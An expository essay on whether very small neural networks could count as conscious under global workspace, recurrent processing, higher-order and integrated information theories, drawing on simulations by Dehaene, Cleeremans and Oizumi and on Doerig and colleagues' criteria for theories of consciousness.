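It is debatable whether a single unit can be a specialised process. A and B are specialised in that each handles one stimulus and ignores the other. But a human visual system separates objects from their backgrounds and recognises faces, and much of this happens without consciousness. A only passes on a number, which can affect behaviour only through the workspace because A has no direct connection to M. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examined a list of conditions by Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai, under which each specialised module must have its own space of high-level representations, such as visual features or word meanings. A single number would hardly qualify. However, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject some of that list as too specific to one kind of machine learning, and their own first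 condition requires only a set of parallel processing modules.

Broadcast raises a similar problem. If "global" means "to every process connected to the workspace", the six units satisfy the condition, because there are only four such processes. Broadcast shifts the outputs of two of them, A and B, by only a tenth, so only M and R make real use of the content. If "global" implies many different users, two is probably too few, but no one has said how many would be enough. Albantakis regards this as a general weakness of the theory, which has no formal definition of broadcasting that can be applied to an arbitrary system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules but don't specify a number.

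Ignition is easier to assess. *The Ignition Index* (2026), which looks for workspace-like dynamics in language models, describes the probability that a stimulus of strength s will ignite the workspace with the formula

P(ignition) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s − s₀)))

Here s₀ is the threshold, and β measures how abrupt the change is. With a small β, ignition becomes gradually more likely as the stimulus gets stronger. With a very large β, ignition is almost impossible just below the threshold and almost certain just above it. For a single stimulus, the six-unit network is the extreme case, in which β is infinite and s₀ is 0.6. The suddenness comes from the on-off units, and even one such unit with no loop would respond just as suddenly. The loop makes the activity outlast the stimulus.

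*The Ignition Index* also lists four architectural requirements for sharp ignition: a shared medium for broadcasting, competition by inhibition, activity that amplifies itself once it crosses a threshold, and limited capacity. The six units clearly have the second and third. It is less clear that they have a shared medium, since WA receives signals only from A and WB only from B. One could equally describe the workspace as two private lines that interfere with each other.

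Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's second condition requires that both the specialists' activity and the current state of the workspace affect which signals enter the workspace. The six-unit network has a connection through which the workspace can influence its own input, but this connection has little effect. Deleting every 0.1 from the specialists' rules does not change the behavior of the workspace units in any of the four runs. The workspace still affects which signals get in, because WA directly suppresses WB, but that is a very limited form of attention.

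The network fails Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's third condition, which requires the workspace to maintain and manipulate representations, including by making them more coherent with one another and over time. They mention Baars's suggestion that people need the workspace to combine two words into a new concept, as in "potato soup". WA and WB can't combine anything, because when both are on, their effects on M cancel out.

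The last failure can be partly fixed in the seven-unit version by having R lower the output of the specialist it last recorded by 0.2 and raise the other's by 0.2. With steady stimuli of a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, WA comes on for two steps, the workspace is empty for two, WB comes on for two, and the cycle repeats. The weaker stimulus could never have ignited WB alone, but it now does because the added 0.2 brings 0.5 up to 0.7. Seven units can therefore visit two specialists in succession. Butlin and colleagues had in mind a system that does this to carry out a complex task, and this one has no task. How much machinery a task would add depends on what counts as complex.

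### The theorists' own simulations

The workspace theorists built their own small models for a different purpose. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, simulated the Stroop task. In its hard version, a person sees a colour word such as "green" printed in red ink and has to name the ink colour, which takes effort because reading the word is more automatic.

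Besides the four word units and four colour units, their model had four units for spoken names, a set of workspace units, and signals for reward and vigilance. Each unit stood for about 100 neurons. Direct connections from words to names were stronger than those from colours to names, so the network could read words, or name colours with no word present, without using its workspace. When the task changed to naming the ink colour despite a conflicting word, the network at first kept reading the words. The resulting errors raised vigilance and set off a partly random search through patterns of workspace activity. In the run they described, the search lasted about 30 trials and ended when the network found a pattern that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units. With further practice the direct connections adapted, and workspace activity disappeared.

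The six-unit network doesn't learn, and its specialists have no route to action that bypasses the workspace, so it can't distinguish a routine task from an effortful one. The 1998 model could also clear its own workspace, because negative reward weakened the connections that kept the current pattern active.

Dehaene and colleagues compared the model with brain-imaging findings only in broad terms. They noted that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, two areas towards the front of the brain, are active during effortful tasks. Activity there falls with practice and returns when the situation changes, much as it does in the simulated workspace. They wrote that the model "does not aim at an exhaustive description of a 'conscious workspace'", and they listed its lack of any representation of itself among its shortcomings. Adding one might let the simulated organism reflect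 on its own processes, but they did not say that this would make it conscious.

The second simulation, which Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux published in 2003, is more detailed. Sergent reprinted the paper in her doctoral thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience* (2005). It models the attentional blink with 960 spiking neurons in eight columns of 120. Each of the two stimuli has a column in each of four areas. The stimuli compete by inhibition only in the two higher areas, which represent the workspace. Feedback from higher to lower areas amplifies whichever stimulus is winning.

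A second stimulus presented 150 milliseconds after the first activated only the lower areas. A second stimulus presented at 250 milliseconds, after the activity from the first had decayed, activated all four areas. When the researchers removed or weakened the long-distance feedback connections, the blink disappeared. Feedback is therefore essential in this model, whereas the six-unit network can do without feedback to its specialists. Activity in the higher areas dies away mainly because neurons that have fired for some time become harder to excite. Unit C does this job in the seven-unit network. Sergent suggested in the thesis that a separate mechanism for redirecting attention might also help to end the blink in people.

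At a fixed interval between the stimuli, small fluctuations in background activity determined whether the second stimulus ignited the higher areas. Activity in those areas was either high or low on each trial, and seldom in between. This is more interesting than the sharp threshold of the six units, because the average firing of a large group of neurons could have risen gradually. The abruptness therefore depended on how the neurons interacted.

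The researchers tested this prediction on ten students, who watched a rapid stream of letters containing two targets and rated how visible the second one was on a continuous scale. When it came about 260 milliseconds after the first, they saw it fully on roughly half the trials and rated it completely unseen on the rest, almost never choosing an intermediate rating. In a control experiment without the first target, their ratings rose gradually the longer the target stayed on the screen, so they were able to use the middle of the scale. The simulation also reproduced the general pattern of electrical brain activity during the blink, in which the early responses to the second target remain but a later wave, the P300, largely disappears. It was less accurate about the blink's timing.

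That is strong support for the workspace theory's account of when people report having seen something. It leaves open whether the simulated neurons saw anything, and the researchers did not claim they did. They called the model a "minimal network" and used the firing rate in its higher areas as an index of whether a person could report the stimulus. The model has no units for action or long-term memory to receive the content, and they expected "brain-scale propagation" only in a larger simulation. On the broadcast condition alone, the six-unit network arguably does better than the 960-neuron model, because its workspace sends content to units for action and memory.

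Albantakis points out that the 1998 and 2003 models were meant to explain particular findings about the brain, not to identify the smallest system that could be conscious. Their makers can therefore build a workspace without calling it conscious and still be consistent. However, neither paper specifies which additions would make such a model conscious, and without that the theory can't explain why 960 simulated neurons, or six units, should not be enough for consciousness.

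## Small networks for recurrent, higher-order and integrated information theories

A miniature workspace needs several units because workspace theorists list several conditions, but recurrent processing theory appears to have just one. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* states Lamme's hypothesis that any system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones.

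The looped pair of units that Herzog and colleagues used meets this condition. According to the hypothesis, the pair would be unconscious without the feedback connection, even though the first unit would still pass its signal to the second.

### Feedback and perceptual organisation

Lamme's evidence comes from much larger systems. When a second image follows a first after about 40 milliseconds, people often fail to see the first one. The first image still triggers activity that runs forward through the visual areas, but activity from the second suppresses the feedback that would normally follow. Lamme and his collaborators also recorded from the primary visual cortex of monkeys looking at a square of line segments on a background of segments with a different orientation. The neurons at first responded equally to segments inside and outside the square, and a little later more strongly to those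 inside. According to *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020), the first response remained when a monkey was under anaesthesia or failed to see the square, but the later difference disappeared.

These experiments link feedback to seeing in primates, but the general hypothesis is broader. *Consciousness in the Brain* attributes a narrower claim to Lamme, that recurrent interactions within sensory cortices are sufficient for consciousness. Two isolated units are not a sensory cortex, so they are not a counterexample to this narrower claim. However, it leaves open which features of a sensory cortex matter for consciousness.

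Lamme's 2020 paper contains a possible answer. He sorted visual functions by whether the brain still performs them when a person doesn't see the stimulus. The brain can extract orientation and colour, and even classify a shape as a face, without conscious seeing. But it seems to group scattered elements into an object, and separate that object from its background, only when the person sees the object or could see it by paying attention. Lamme therefore regards this perceptual organisation, which depends on feedback, as the step from unconscious to conscious vision. He presents it as a correlate of seeing, and treats the claim that it is necessary and sufficient for seeing as still needing an argument.

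Four units are enough for a crude form of perceptual organisation, even though it sounds much more demanding than a loop. In this invented example, three detectors each respond to one line segment, with an output of 1 if it leans right and −1 if it leans left. A fourth unit adds up their outputs to get a total, T, and feeds −0.2T back to each detector. Suppose the middle segment leans left and the other two lean right. The first responses are 1, −1 and 1, which are equal in size. T is then 1, so the next responses are 0.8, −1.2 and 0.8, and after some further steps they settle at 0.875, −1.125 and 0.875. The odd segment now has the strongest response. As in Lamme's monkeys, the difference appears only after the first response and depends on feedback. If all three segments lean right, the responses settle at 0.625 each, so no segment stands out.

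Lamme could fairly reply that this isn't what he means. A person sees the textured square as lying in front of a background that continues behind it, and nothing in the four units corresponds to that. But he hasn't specified how much organisation is enough.

He has also suggested that the extent of the processing matters. In a section of a 2015 paper entitled *Is it all about distance, or time?*, he noted that separating a figure from its background requires information to travel about 20 millimetres across the visual cortex. He also cited a study of brain-damaged patients in which shared electrical activity at distances of 10 centimetres or more distinguished those with some consciousness from those in a vegetative state. He did not specify how far the processing must extend. Distance alone can hardly be the missing condition, because two neurons with very long fibres would meet it, as would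 the long line of neurons that Herzog and colleagues imagined. Distance may matter in a brain because so much processing happens along the way, but then the theory needs to describe that processing.

Lamme recognises the difficulty. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), he observed that many theories seem to imply a high degree of panpsychism, the view that all beings or even lifeless objects have experiences, and asked what "missing ingredients" could set a lower limit. The forum post *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism* quotes a passage, apparently from the same paper, which concedes that two reciprocally connected neurons are enough to distinguish feedforward from recurrent processing. Adding a third neuron makes it possible to distinguish local from global recurrence.

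Some researchers already thought that loops were essential to consciousness without claiming that they were sufficient. *Open and closed loops* treats consciousness as a kind of closed-loop processing, but it also describes a computational model of attention that relies heavily on feedback and that, according to its makers, does not explain consciousness.

Theories based on synchronous firing are even easier to satisfy. Herzog and colleagues used three interconnected neurons, but two unconnected units will switch on and off together if they receive the same on-off signal. There is also a counterexample in a large network, the human brain. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) point out that people lose consciousness during generalised seizures, when brain activity is intense and synchronous. Synchrony theorists therefore need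 to specify which neurons must fire together and what this must accomplish, whatever they think of tiny networks.

### One unit that responds to another

Herzog and colleagues mentioned higher-order theories only in passing and built no network for them. The best-known version is David Rosenthal's. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) summarises it as the claim that people are conscious in virtue of being conscious that they are conscious. The theory requires a metarepresentation, a representation of one of the system's own representations, and this requirement is more useful for building a network.

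On the loosest reading, a system needs only two units to satisfy a higher-order theory. The first-order unit, F, turns on when there is light, and the higher-order unit, H, turns on when F is on. If responding to F's state counts as representing it, the system represents one of its own states, and the theory implies that F's state is conscious. Lamme's hypothesis implies that it is not, because there is no feedback from H to F.

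Cleeremans and colleagues would not accept that H represents F's state in the relevant sense. They illustrated what is missing with a network, described by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986, that learned to complete statements about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto". Although nobody had labelled the people by nationality, some of the network's internal units came to respond to whether a person was English or Italian. One could say that the network was sensitive to nationality, but it had no access to that fact. It could use what it had learned only to complete the statements. Following Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, Cleeremans and colleagues describe this knowledge as "in" the system but not "for" the system.

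### Networks that bet on another network's answers

To make such knowledge available to the system, they added a second network whose input was the internal activity of the first. In one simulation, the first network had 20 input units, 5 internal or "hidden" units and 10 output units, and learned to recognise ten digits. The second network received only the activity of the 5 hidden units, and learned to reconstruct the state of all 35 units in the first. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second network had improved more at its task, relative to where it started, than the first had at recognising digits. So the hidden units carried usable information about the state of the whole first network before that network could recognise digits well.

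In another simulation, the second network placed bets. The first network again recognised digits, this time with 7 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its hidden units fed 100 hidden units in the second network, which had one output for a high bet and one for a low bet. The second network was supposed to bet high when the first had identified the digit and low when it hadn't. Researchers had recently proposed the same test for people, on the theory that people who are aware of what they know will bet on it.

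At the start of training, the first network was nearly always wrong, so the second did well by betting low. Its betting then got worse until about the 40th pass, when the first network was right half the time and the bets were no better than chance. After that, the second network bet high more often and improved. Cleeremans and colleagues suggested that at the turning point it was beginning to look for a criterion to separate right answers from wrong ones. They may be right, but a network can also do well by betting low early and high late without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, because the first network's success rate has risen.

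Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) improved the design in *Know thyself*. In two of their three simulations, the first network was trained to reproduce its input, and a layer of "comparator" units calculated the difference between each input and the corresponding output. The second network based its bets on these differences, so it had access to the first network's errors instead of its hidden activity.

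The first simulation modelled a blindsight patient known as GY, who had to locate a stimulus and then bet on his answer. Fifteen networks learned a similar task, and the researchers imitated faint stimuli by adding noise to the input. With clear stimuli, the networks were right on 80% of trials and bet appropriately on 66%. With noisy stimuli, they were still right on 78.5% of trials but bet appropriately on only 48.5%, which is close to chance. GY had located faint stimuli correctly on 74% of trials and bet appropriately on 32%.

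Pasquali and colleagues considered this a good fit. However, their figures imply that the networks bet high on 37% of their correct answers to noisy stimuli and 9% of their wrong ones. GY bet high on 16% of his correct answers and 23% of his wrong ones. The networks had become too cautious, but unlike GY, they still bet high more often when they were right. The simulation reproduces the overall drop in good betting, but not what seems most interesting about blindsight, that the patient has no idea which of his guesses are correct.

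The second simulation used strings of letters from an artificial grammar, which people can learn to recognise without being able to state the rules. The second network first learned to bet using random patterns. The researchers then reset the first network, left the second unchanged, and trained the first on the grammar. After a short training period, the first network classified 72% of strings correctly, and 56% of the bets were appropriate. After a longer one, the figures were 98% and 65%, although always betting high would have been appropriate 98% of the time. The betting scores are unimpressive, but the design shows that a network can learn to assess another's accuracy on one kind of material and apply this to new material.

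In the third simulation, the first network chose between decks of cards and the second bet on whether the chosen card would win. The second network received the first's hidden activity without a comparator, and both learned together from the results. When the second network learned slowly, good betting developed later than good choices, much as it does in people. When it learned fast, the two improved together. Pasquali and colleagues did not think this second network represented the first one's accuracy, and they described its knowledge as still "in" the system. By that standard, the betting network of 2007 didn't represent the first network's accuracy either, since it also received the first network's hidden activity and had no comparator.

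The researchers who built these systems did not consider any of them a candidate for consciousness. Pasquali and colleagues called it "obvious" that their networks were not conscious, and declined to say that the mechanism was sufficient or even necessary for awareness in general. The 2007 paper seems less cautious. Its central claim is that a system is conscious "if and only if" it has learned something about how it represents the world. On a plain reading, the digit networks had done that. Two provisos stated just before that claim exclude them: the system must have learned about its representations by itself, over its development, and it must care what happens to it. Cleeremans and colleagues thought no artificial system of the time could care in this way. The requirement to care is the main reason small networks don't qualify, and the simulations don't model it.

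### Responding to a state and representing it

The comparator can also be tiny. Suppose F outputs 1 ("light") if a stimulus's strength, x, is at least 0.5, and 0 ("dark") otherwise. Unit D measures the gap between x and F's output, and unit W outputs a high bet if the gap is less than 0.25 and a low bet otherwise. For x = 0.9, F outputs 1, the gap is 0.1 and the bet is high. For x = 0.6, F also outputs 1, but the gap is 0.4 and the bet is low. For x = 0.1, F outputs 0, the gap is 0.1 and the bet is high again. The bet therefore depends on how clear-cut F's answer is, not on whether it is "light" or "dark".

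A sceptic can describe the same network without mentioning representation, by calling W a detector of very bright or very dim light. F's answer depends entirely on x, so W bets high whenever the light is at either extreme.

If damage to F makes it answer "dark" when x is 0.9, the gap becomes 0.9 and W bets low. A detector of extreme brightness would be unaffected, so W responds to F's state. But many philosophers hold that a representation must also be capable of being wrong. If a fault in D makes W bet high on a mistaken answer, the wiring doesn't determine whether W has misrepresented F or just responded normally to a faulty input. Deciding that requires a standard for what W is supposed to do.

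Training could supply the standard for what counts as an error. In the networks of Pasquali and colleagues, a high bet on a wrong answer counted as an error because the training procedure corrected it. A theorist who accepts this standard has to accept that very small networks can represent their own states, since even a network of three units can be trained.

Higher-order theorists can ask for more. Pasquali and colleagues adopted Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner's idea that a system must represent both a content, such as "there is light", and its own attitude to that content, such as knowing it, hoping for it or fearing it. W's bet is at most a weak approximation of one such attitude. Rolls (2020), in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, requires higher-order thoughts with a syntax, which the system uses to work out which of its steps deserve credit or blame. *Meta-representations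 as representations of processes* proposes that a metarepresentation should represent a whole computation, such as how a network converts inputs into outputs, and not merely the network's current state. Such a system could compare how its different networks work. Neither H nor W does anything like this. These two requirements are demanding for different reasons, and it isn't clear that meeting them would produce experience.

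### How phi works

Integrated information theorists have made their condition much more precise. Oizumi and colleagues set out version 3.0 of the theory, which starts from claims about experience that they consider self-evident, such as that each experience is a unified whole. From these they derive requirements for a physical system. In outline, one obtains phi as follows:

1. Take a set of units in its current state, and hold everything outside it fixed.
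2. For each unit and each combination of units, work out how its current state narrows down the possible previous and next states of the set.
3. Divide the set into two parts. Replace the signals that run from one part to the other with random noise, in one direction only, and repeat the second step.
4. Measure how much the result has changed. Do this for every possible division in both directions, and keep the smallest change. This is phi.

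If even one cut makes no difference, the set is not a whole, so a purely feedforward network scores zero. No connections run back to its input layer, so replacing signals in that direction with noise changes nothing. The same reasoning applies to what remains after the input layer is removed, so no smaller group within the network qualifies either. Oizumi and colleagues compare such units to an employee who transcribes recordings of a company's board meetings. The board affects him, but he isn't part of it because he can't give it feedback.

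The simplest system with a positive phi is the loop in which A and B each copy the other's previous state. If A is on now, B was on one step ago and will be on at the next step. Without knowing A's state, we would give each of these a 50% chance. The difference between certainty and an even chance is 0.5 on the theory's measure of distance. A's integrated information is the smaller of its values for the past and the future, which are both 0.5 here. B's is also 0.5, and the joint state of the two units adds nothing.

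Now replace the signal from A to B with noise. A no longer has an effect within the pair, and B no longer has a cause within it. A unit needs both to count, so both drop out. Each contributes its integrated information multiplied by its total distance from specifying nothing:

Φ = 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1

Cutting the connection from B to A gives the same result, so phi is 1.

### The photodiode

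The "minimally conscious photodiode" of Oizumi and colleagues is this loop with a light sensor attached. A detector, D, receives two outside inputs and one from a second unit, P, each with a weight of 1, and turns on if they total at least 2. P copies D's previous state. When exactly one outside input is on, D turns on only if P was on, so each unit copies the other. Oizumi and colleagues give the system a phi of 1 and conclude that it is conscious, "albeit minimally so".

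They don't think that the device sees light. The states of D and P specify something only about each other, so a temperature sensor with the same internal wiring would have the same experience, which they describe roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this". The wiring also seems to imply that the experience would come and go with the illumination, because when both outside inputs are on, or neither is, P makes no difference to D and the loop is effectively broken.

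An ordinary photodiode, which converts light into an output without feedback, is not conscious on this account. Tononi's 2004 paper, *An information integration theory of consciousness*, used a simple photodiode as an example of something that "presumably" does not see light and dark. The 2014 paper reaches the same conclusion about the photodiode without feedback, but adds a version with a feedback loop that is conscious according to the theory.

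The theory also has the surprising consequence that a larger system can be less conscious than a smaller one. Oizumi and colleagues describe a system with feedback whose phi is 0.76 in the state they examine. It must have at least five units, since 17 of its units and combinations of units specify something irreducible. Yet its phi, which is supposed to measure the quantity of consciousness, is lower than that of the two-unit photodiode. Oizumi and colleagues also construct a feedforward network that matches the larger system's outputs for at least four time steps, using many more units and connections. According to the theory, this network has no experience at all.

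According to integrated information theory, a system can also be conscious while inactive. Four units in a ring, each copying its neighbour, have positive phi even when all four are off, because each unit's state still constrains the past and future states of the others. On this view, the ignition and broadcast in the six-unit workspace are irrelevant to whether it is conscious, and its action and memory units are outside any conscious system because they send nothing back to the other units.

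Herzog and colleagues asked what happens to consciousness when someone connects two small conscious networks, and raised this as a difficulty for anyone who accepts that such networks are conscious. Under integrated information theory, when sets of units overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. If the connected whole has a higher phi than either part, there is one experience. If a part has a higher phi than the whole, that part has its own experience and the whole has none. Oizumi and colleagues expect a human brain to contain one dominant conscious system, possibly alongside many minimally conscious ones that interact with it.

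Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) revised the mathematics in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, so the photodiode's value of 1 can't be assumed to carry over. They did not add a minimum size. *System Integrated Information* lists the properties that version 4.0 starts from: experience exists for itself and is specific, unitary, definite and structured. None of these specifies a number of parts. According to *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0’s Realist Idealism*, the theory's proponents claim that the corresponding physical requirements are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for any physical system to be conscious. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that they identify conscious systems as the candidates with maximal integrated information. A very small system that meets the requirements therefore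 counts as conscious, as long as no overlapping system has a higher value.

### Central claims and loose wording

If experience is identical to an integrated cause-effect structure, then a pair of units with such a structure has an experience. Integrated information theorists openly accept this implication, and they can't avoid it by clarifying a term. The small network argument can still challenge them, but only by defending the premise that the photodiode lacks experience.

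Recurrent processing theory is in a less stable position. One of its central claims is that any system with feedback is conscious, and two units are enough for feedback. If Lamme instead means that consciousness requires sufficiently rich perceptual organisation, the two units don't qualify, but then feedback alone no longer explains consciousness, and nobody has specified how rich the organisation must be. Synchrony theorists have to make a similar choice, and they must also explain why consciousness is often lost during seizures, when neurons are highly synchronised.

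The two-unit network satisfies higher-order theories only if "represents" is read as "responds to", which few of their proponents would accept. The "if and only if" statement of 2007 is loosely worded and makes the theory look easier to satisfy than its proponents intend. But a stricter reading protects the theory only if it comes with an account of representation that gives a principled reason to exclude the three-unit comparator. The betting networks don't provide such an account. They show that a fairly simple system can learn to evaluate its own answers, which makes it harder to argue that self-evaluation is what small networks lack.

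## The argument as a test for thirteen theories

Herzog and colleagues proposed small networks as a benchmark in 2007 but did not score theories systematically. Herzog did this in 2020 with Adrien Doerig and Aaron Schurger. By then there were dozens of theories of consciousness, some based on quantum physics and others on ordinary computation, and most theorists ignored one another's work. Doerig and colleagues suspected that theories had multiplied because researchers had no strict criteria for how data should constrain them. They set aside the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with experience, and asked only how well theories explain observable differences, such as the one between sleep and waking.

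They took it for granted that a theory should have a clear scope and a mechanism that is both necessary and sufficient to explain the data. They then added four criteria:

1. **Paradigm cases.** A theory should explain cases that have both a conscious and an unconscious version. For example, a second arrow can make a briefly flashed arrow invisible, yet people still respond faster when the two point the same way. Without an unconscious version, researchers may be studying something that merely accompanies consciousness.
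2. **The unfolding argument.** If a theory ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another, its proponents must explain how experiments could support or refute it, since a system with different internal connections could behave identically.
3. **Small and large networks.** Theorists should say whether tiny networks that meet their conditions are conscious, and deal with the consequences of their answer.
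4. **Other systems.** A theory should make specific predictions about which systems other than awake humans are conscious, or its proponents should explain why only humans can be.

### Why a theory needs two limits

A theorist who denies that the small networks are conscious has to admit that her theory's conditions aren't sufficient for consciousness and find out what is missing. Doerig and colleagues warn that the missing condition may explain more about consciousness than the original mechanism does.

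A theorist who accepts that the small networks are conscious needs a rule for exactly which systems qualify. Doerig and colleagues argue that data can't help her choose one. Researchers can compare a visible arrow with an invisible one because people report the difference, but no such comparison exists for a network of three neurons. Her rule will be arbitrary unless she has an independent argument for it.

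Doerig and colleagues call this second position a form of panpsychism, which they define as the view that all or most systems in the universe are conscious to some degree. That description is too strong for some of the theories it is meant to cover. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) presents a theory whose proponents checked it against these criteria and accepted that a small network could be conscious. But the network would have to predict its input, estimate future value and learn actions, and it would need sensors, a means of acting and rewards. Very few systems in the universe meet all these requirements.

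A theorist who accepts that small networks can be conscious also faces the large network argument. If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, although each of us seems to have only one consciousness. Suppose that any group of neurons containing a loop is conscious, and take ten neurons that all connect to one another in both directions. Every group of two or more contains a loop, and there are 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 such groups. The theorist must either explain which of them is conscious or give up the idea that consciousness is unified.

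A theorist needs a principled answer both to how small a conscious system can be and to which of a brain's many overlapping groups of neurons are conscious. Requiring at least a billion neurons wouldn't answer the second question, because a brain with tens of billions contains a vast number of overlapping groups of a billion. A rule that picks one group out of many overlapping ones wouldn't settle whether an isolated pair of neurons is conscious.

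Integrated information theorists answer both with phi and their rule that, among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. Doerig and colleagues reply that other measures also fit the theory's starting assumptions but give very different results, so the choice of phi is partly arbitrary. They also argue that the rule might make the universe the only conscious thing, because a system's phi is never lower than that of its parts. This second objection is weaker, because a whole can have a lower phi than one of its parts. In version 3.0 of the theory, the two-unit loop described earlier has a phi of 1, but if a third unit receives signals from the loop and sends nothing back, the set of three has a phi of 0.

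### How the theories fared

The table below summarises what Doerig and colleagues wrote about each theory and small networks.

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | Do small networks count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | A positive phi | Yes. Its proponents accept that two neurons in a loop are conscious |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback | Yes. Two neurons are enough |
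| Global workspace | Competition and broadcast | Yes. A few neurons can do both |
| Adaptive resonance (Grossberg) | A match between expectations and sensory input | Yes. Even a hierarchy of such matches needs fewer than 100 neurons |
| Higher-order thought | Representing one's own mental state | Only if any two-stage computation counts as a higher-order thought |
| Predictive processing | A model that predicts sensory input | Only if simple predictive networks count |
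| Attention schema | A simplified model of one's own attention | Apparently not, unless the model has a simple computational definition |
| Sensorimotor | Knowing how sensations change with one's actions | No, unless any loop of sensing and acting counts |
| Self comes to mind | Interaction between representations and a bodily self | Not the main problem. The mechanism is too vague to apply to other systems |
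| Thalamocortical loops | Synchronised activity between the thalamus and cortex | Not the main problem. The theory is about a particular brain structure |
| NMDA synapses | A particular type of synapse | Not the main problem, for a similar reason |
| Neural Darwinism | Assemblies of neurons that fire together | Not discussed. The theory fails on paradigm cases |
| Orchestrated objective reduction | Quantum events inside neurons | Not discussed. The theory fails on paradigm cases |

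Global workspace theory did well on the other three criteria. Its proponents have explained masking and the attentional blink, broadcasting doesn't depend on one kind of wiring, and the theory implies that any system with a workspace is conscious. Doerig and colleagues also see this last implication as a problem, because they think two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace are enough to meet the theory's conditions. They add that the brain contains billions of subsystems with this structure, and that one could even describe the immune system as a workspace that broadcasts. Workspace theorists don't usually call any of these conscious, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory must be missing something crucial.

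That verdict relies on a very short list of conditions. The six-unit network built earlier met several of the workspace conditions only if they are interpreted minimally, and it couldn't manipulate its content. Lionel Naccache, a neurologist who has worked on the theory since 2001, was pleased with its overall result, but he maintained in *Hard but so valuable to define hard criteria* (2020) that the theory can solve the small network problem. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) described globally available information as information we can talk about, hold in mind, combine with other thoughts and apply to whatever problem we choose. Two peripheral neurons and a small workspace fall far short of this. Doerig and colleagues tested a weaker theory if this description is part of the theory's condition for consciousness, but their verdict stands if it only describes what the workspace does in humans.

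### How much depends on the reading

Doerig and colleagues say that the ratings reflect their own interpretation. Herzog's assessment of sensorimotor theory, for example, had changed. In 2007, he and his co-authors used a thermostat as a counterexample to O'Regan and Noë's account of perception and action. By 2020, he and his new co-authors thought the loops in the theory seemed too complex for the small network argument to apply. The thermostat now counts against the theory only if its proponents define those loops in simple terms.

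A theory can also avoid the small network argument by naming a part of the brain, as the thalamocortical theory does. The synchronised firing it relies on is easy to build, but the theory must instead explain what is special about the part it names. Workspace theorists name brain areas too, but Doerig and colleagues ignored the anatomy when they assessed workspace theory. This is defensible where the theorists themselves say that machines could be conscious, as Dehaene does. A workspace theorist who limited her claim to human brains would face the other systems criterion instead.

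The rating of adaptive resonance theory is harder to defend, since Grossberg never claimed that every resonant state is conscious. Doerig and colleagues have a stronger case when they ask him which ones are. In his commentary, Grossberg gave examples of unconscious resonances, such as those that stabilise the brain's learning of places during navigation, and explained that they don't include feature detectors driven by the senses. One could attach a sensor to a small resonant network, but Grossberg also thinks that conscious resonances arise only after several stages of processing have made a representation complete enough to guide action. A small network would have to reproduce those stages too.

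In *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?*, Michael Graziano, who developed attention schema theory, argued that a few lines of code that model their own attention would not be conscious. He imagined connecting such a machine to a perfect speech engine that turns its internal information into English. If its model contained only the current direction of attention, the machine would say "Over here!" and nothing about consciousness. If the model depicted attention as a moray eel darting about, the machine would claim to have an eel. It would claim to be conscious only if its model of itself depicted it as having an inner, nonphysical essence. This requirement excludes the simplest networks, but it leaves open how much machinery a network needs to depict something. Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, asked why the argument should spare attention schema and sensorimotor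 theories, given that simple artificial agents might to some degree perform the functions these theories describe.

### Unfolding a network instead of shrinking it

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog published the unfolding argument with Kathryn Hess in 2019. It concerns theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure, particularly integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory.

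A unit that switches on when it receives a flash of light, and then stays on, needs a connection to itself. If the flash comes at the second of three steps, its outputs are 0, 1 and 1. A chain of three units can replace it. Each unit receives the light at a different step, and the second and third also receive the output of the unit before them. The chain gives the same outputs as the original for every pattern of flashes over three steps, but it has no loop. A fourth step would require a fourth unit.

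Researchers can unfold much larger networks in the same way, but the unfolded versions need many more units. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that a feedforward system with a phi of zero can reproduce the behaviour of any system that has feedback and a positive phi. If such a feedforward system replaced a person's brain, she would press the same buttons and give the same reports in every experiment. Yet according to recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, the replacement would not be conscious. Doerig and colleagues conclude that no experiment can test such theories. They add that a system could report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it was experiencing the smell of ham.

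The small network argument does almost the opposite of unfolding. Unfolding preserves a system's behaviour but removes the structure that the theory requires, and usually makes the system larger. *Time consciousness* describes unfolding as adding layers to a network without changing its function. A critic who builds a small network keeps the condition that the theory requires and removes nearly everything else, including most of the behaviour. Unfolding therefore challenges the claim that a structure is necessary to explain the data, whereas a small network challenges the claim that a condition is sufficient for consciousness.

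A theorist can avoid the unfolding argument by defining the condition for consciousness in terms of function. For example, Lamme could say that any system is conscious if it separates objects from their backgrounds, whether or not it uses feedback. An unfolded network that did this would then count as conscious and would no longer be a counterexample. But the four-unit network in the previous section would meet a loose version of this condition, so the small network argument would still apply. If Lamme keeps feedback as the condition, both arguments apply.

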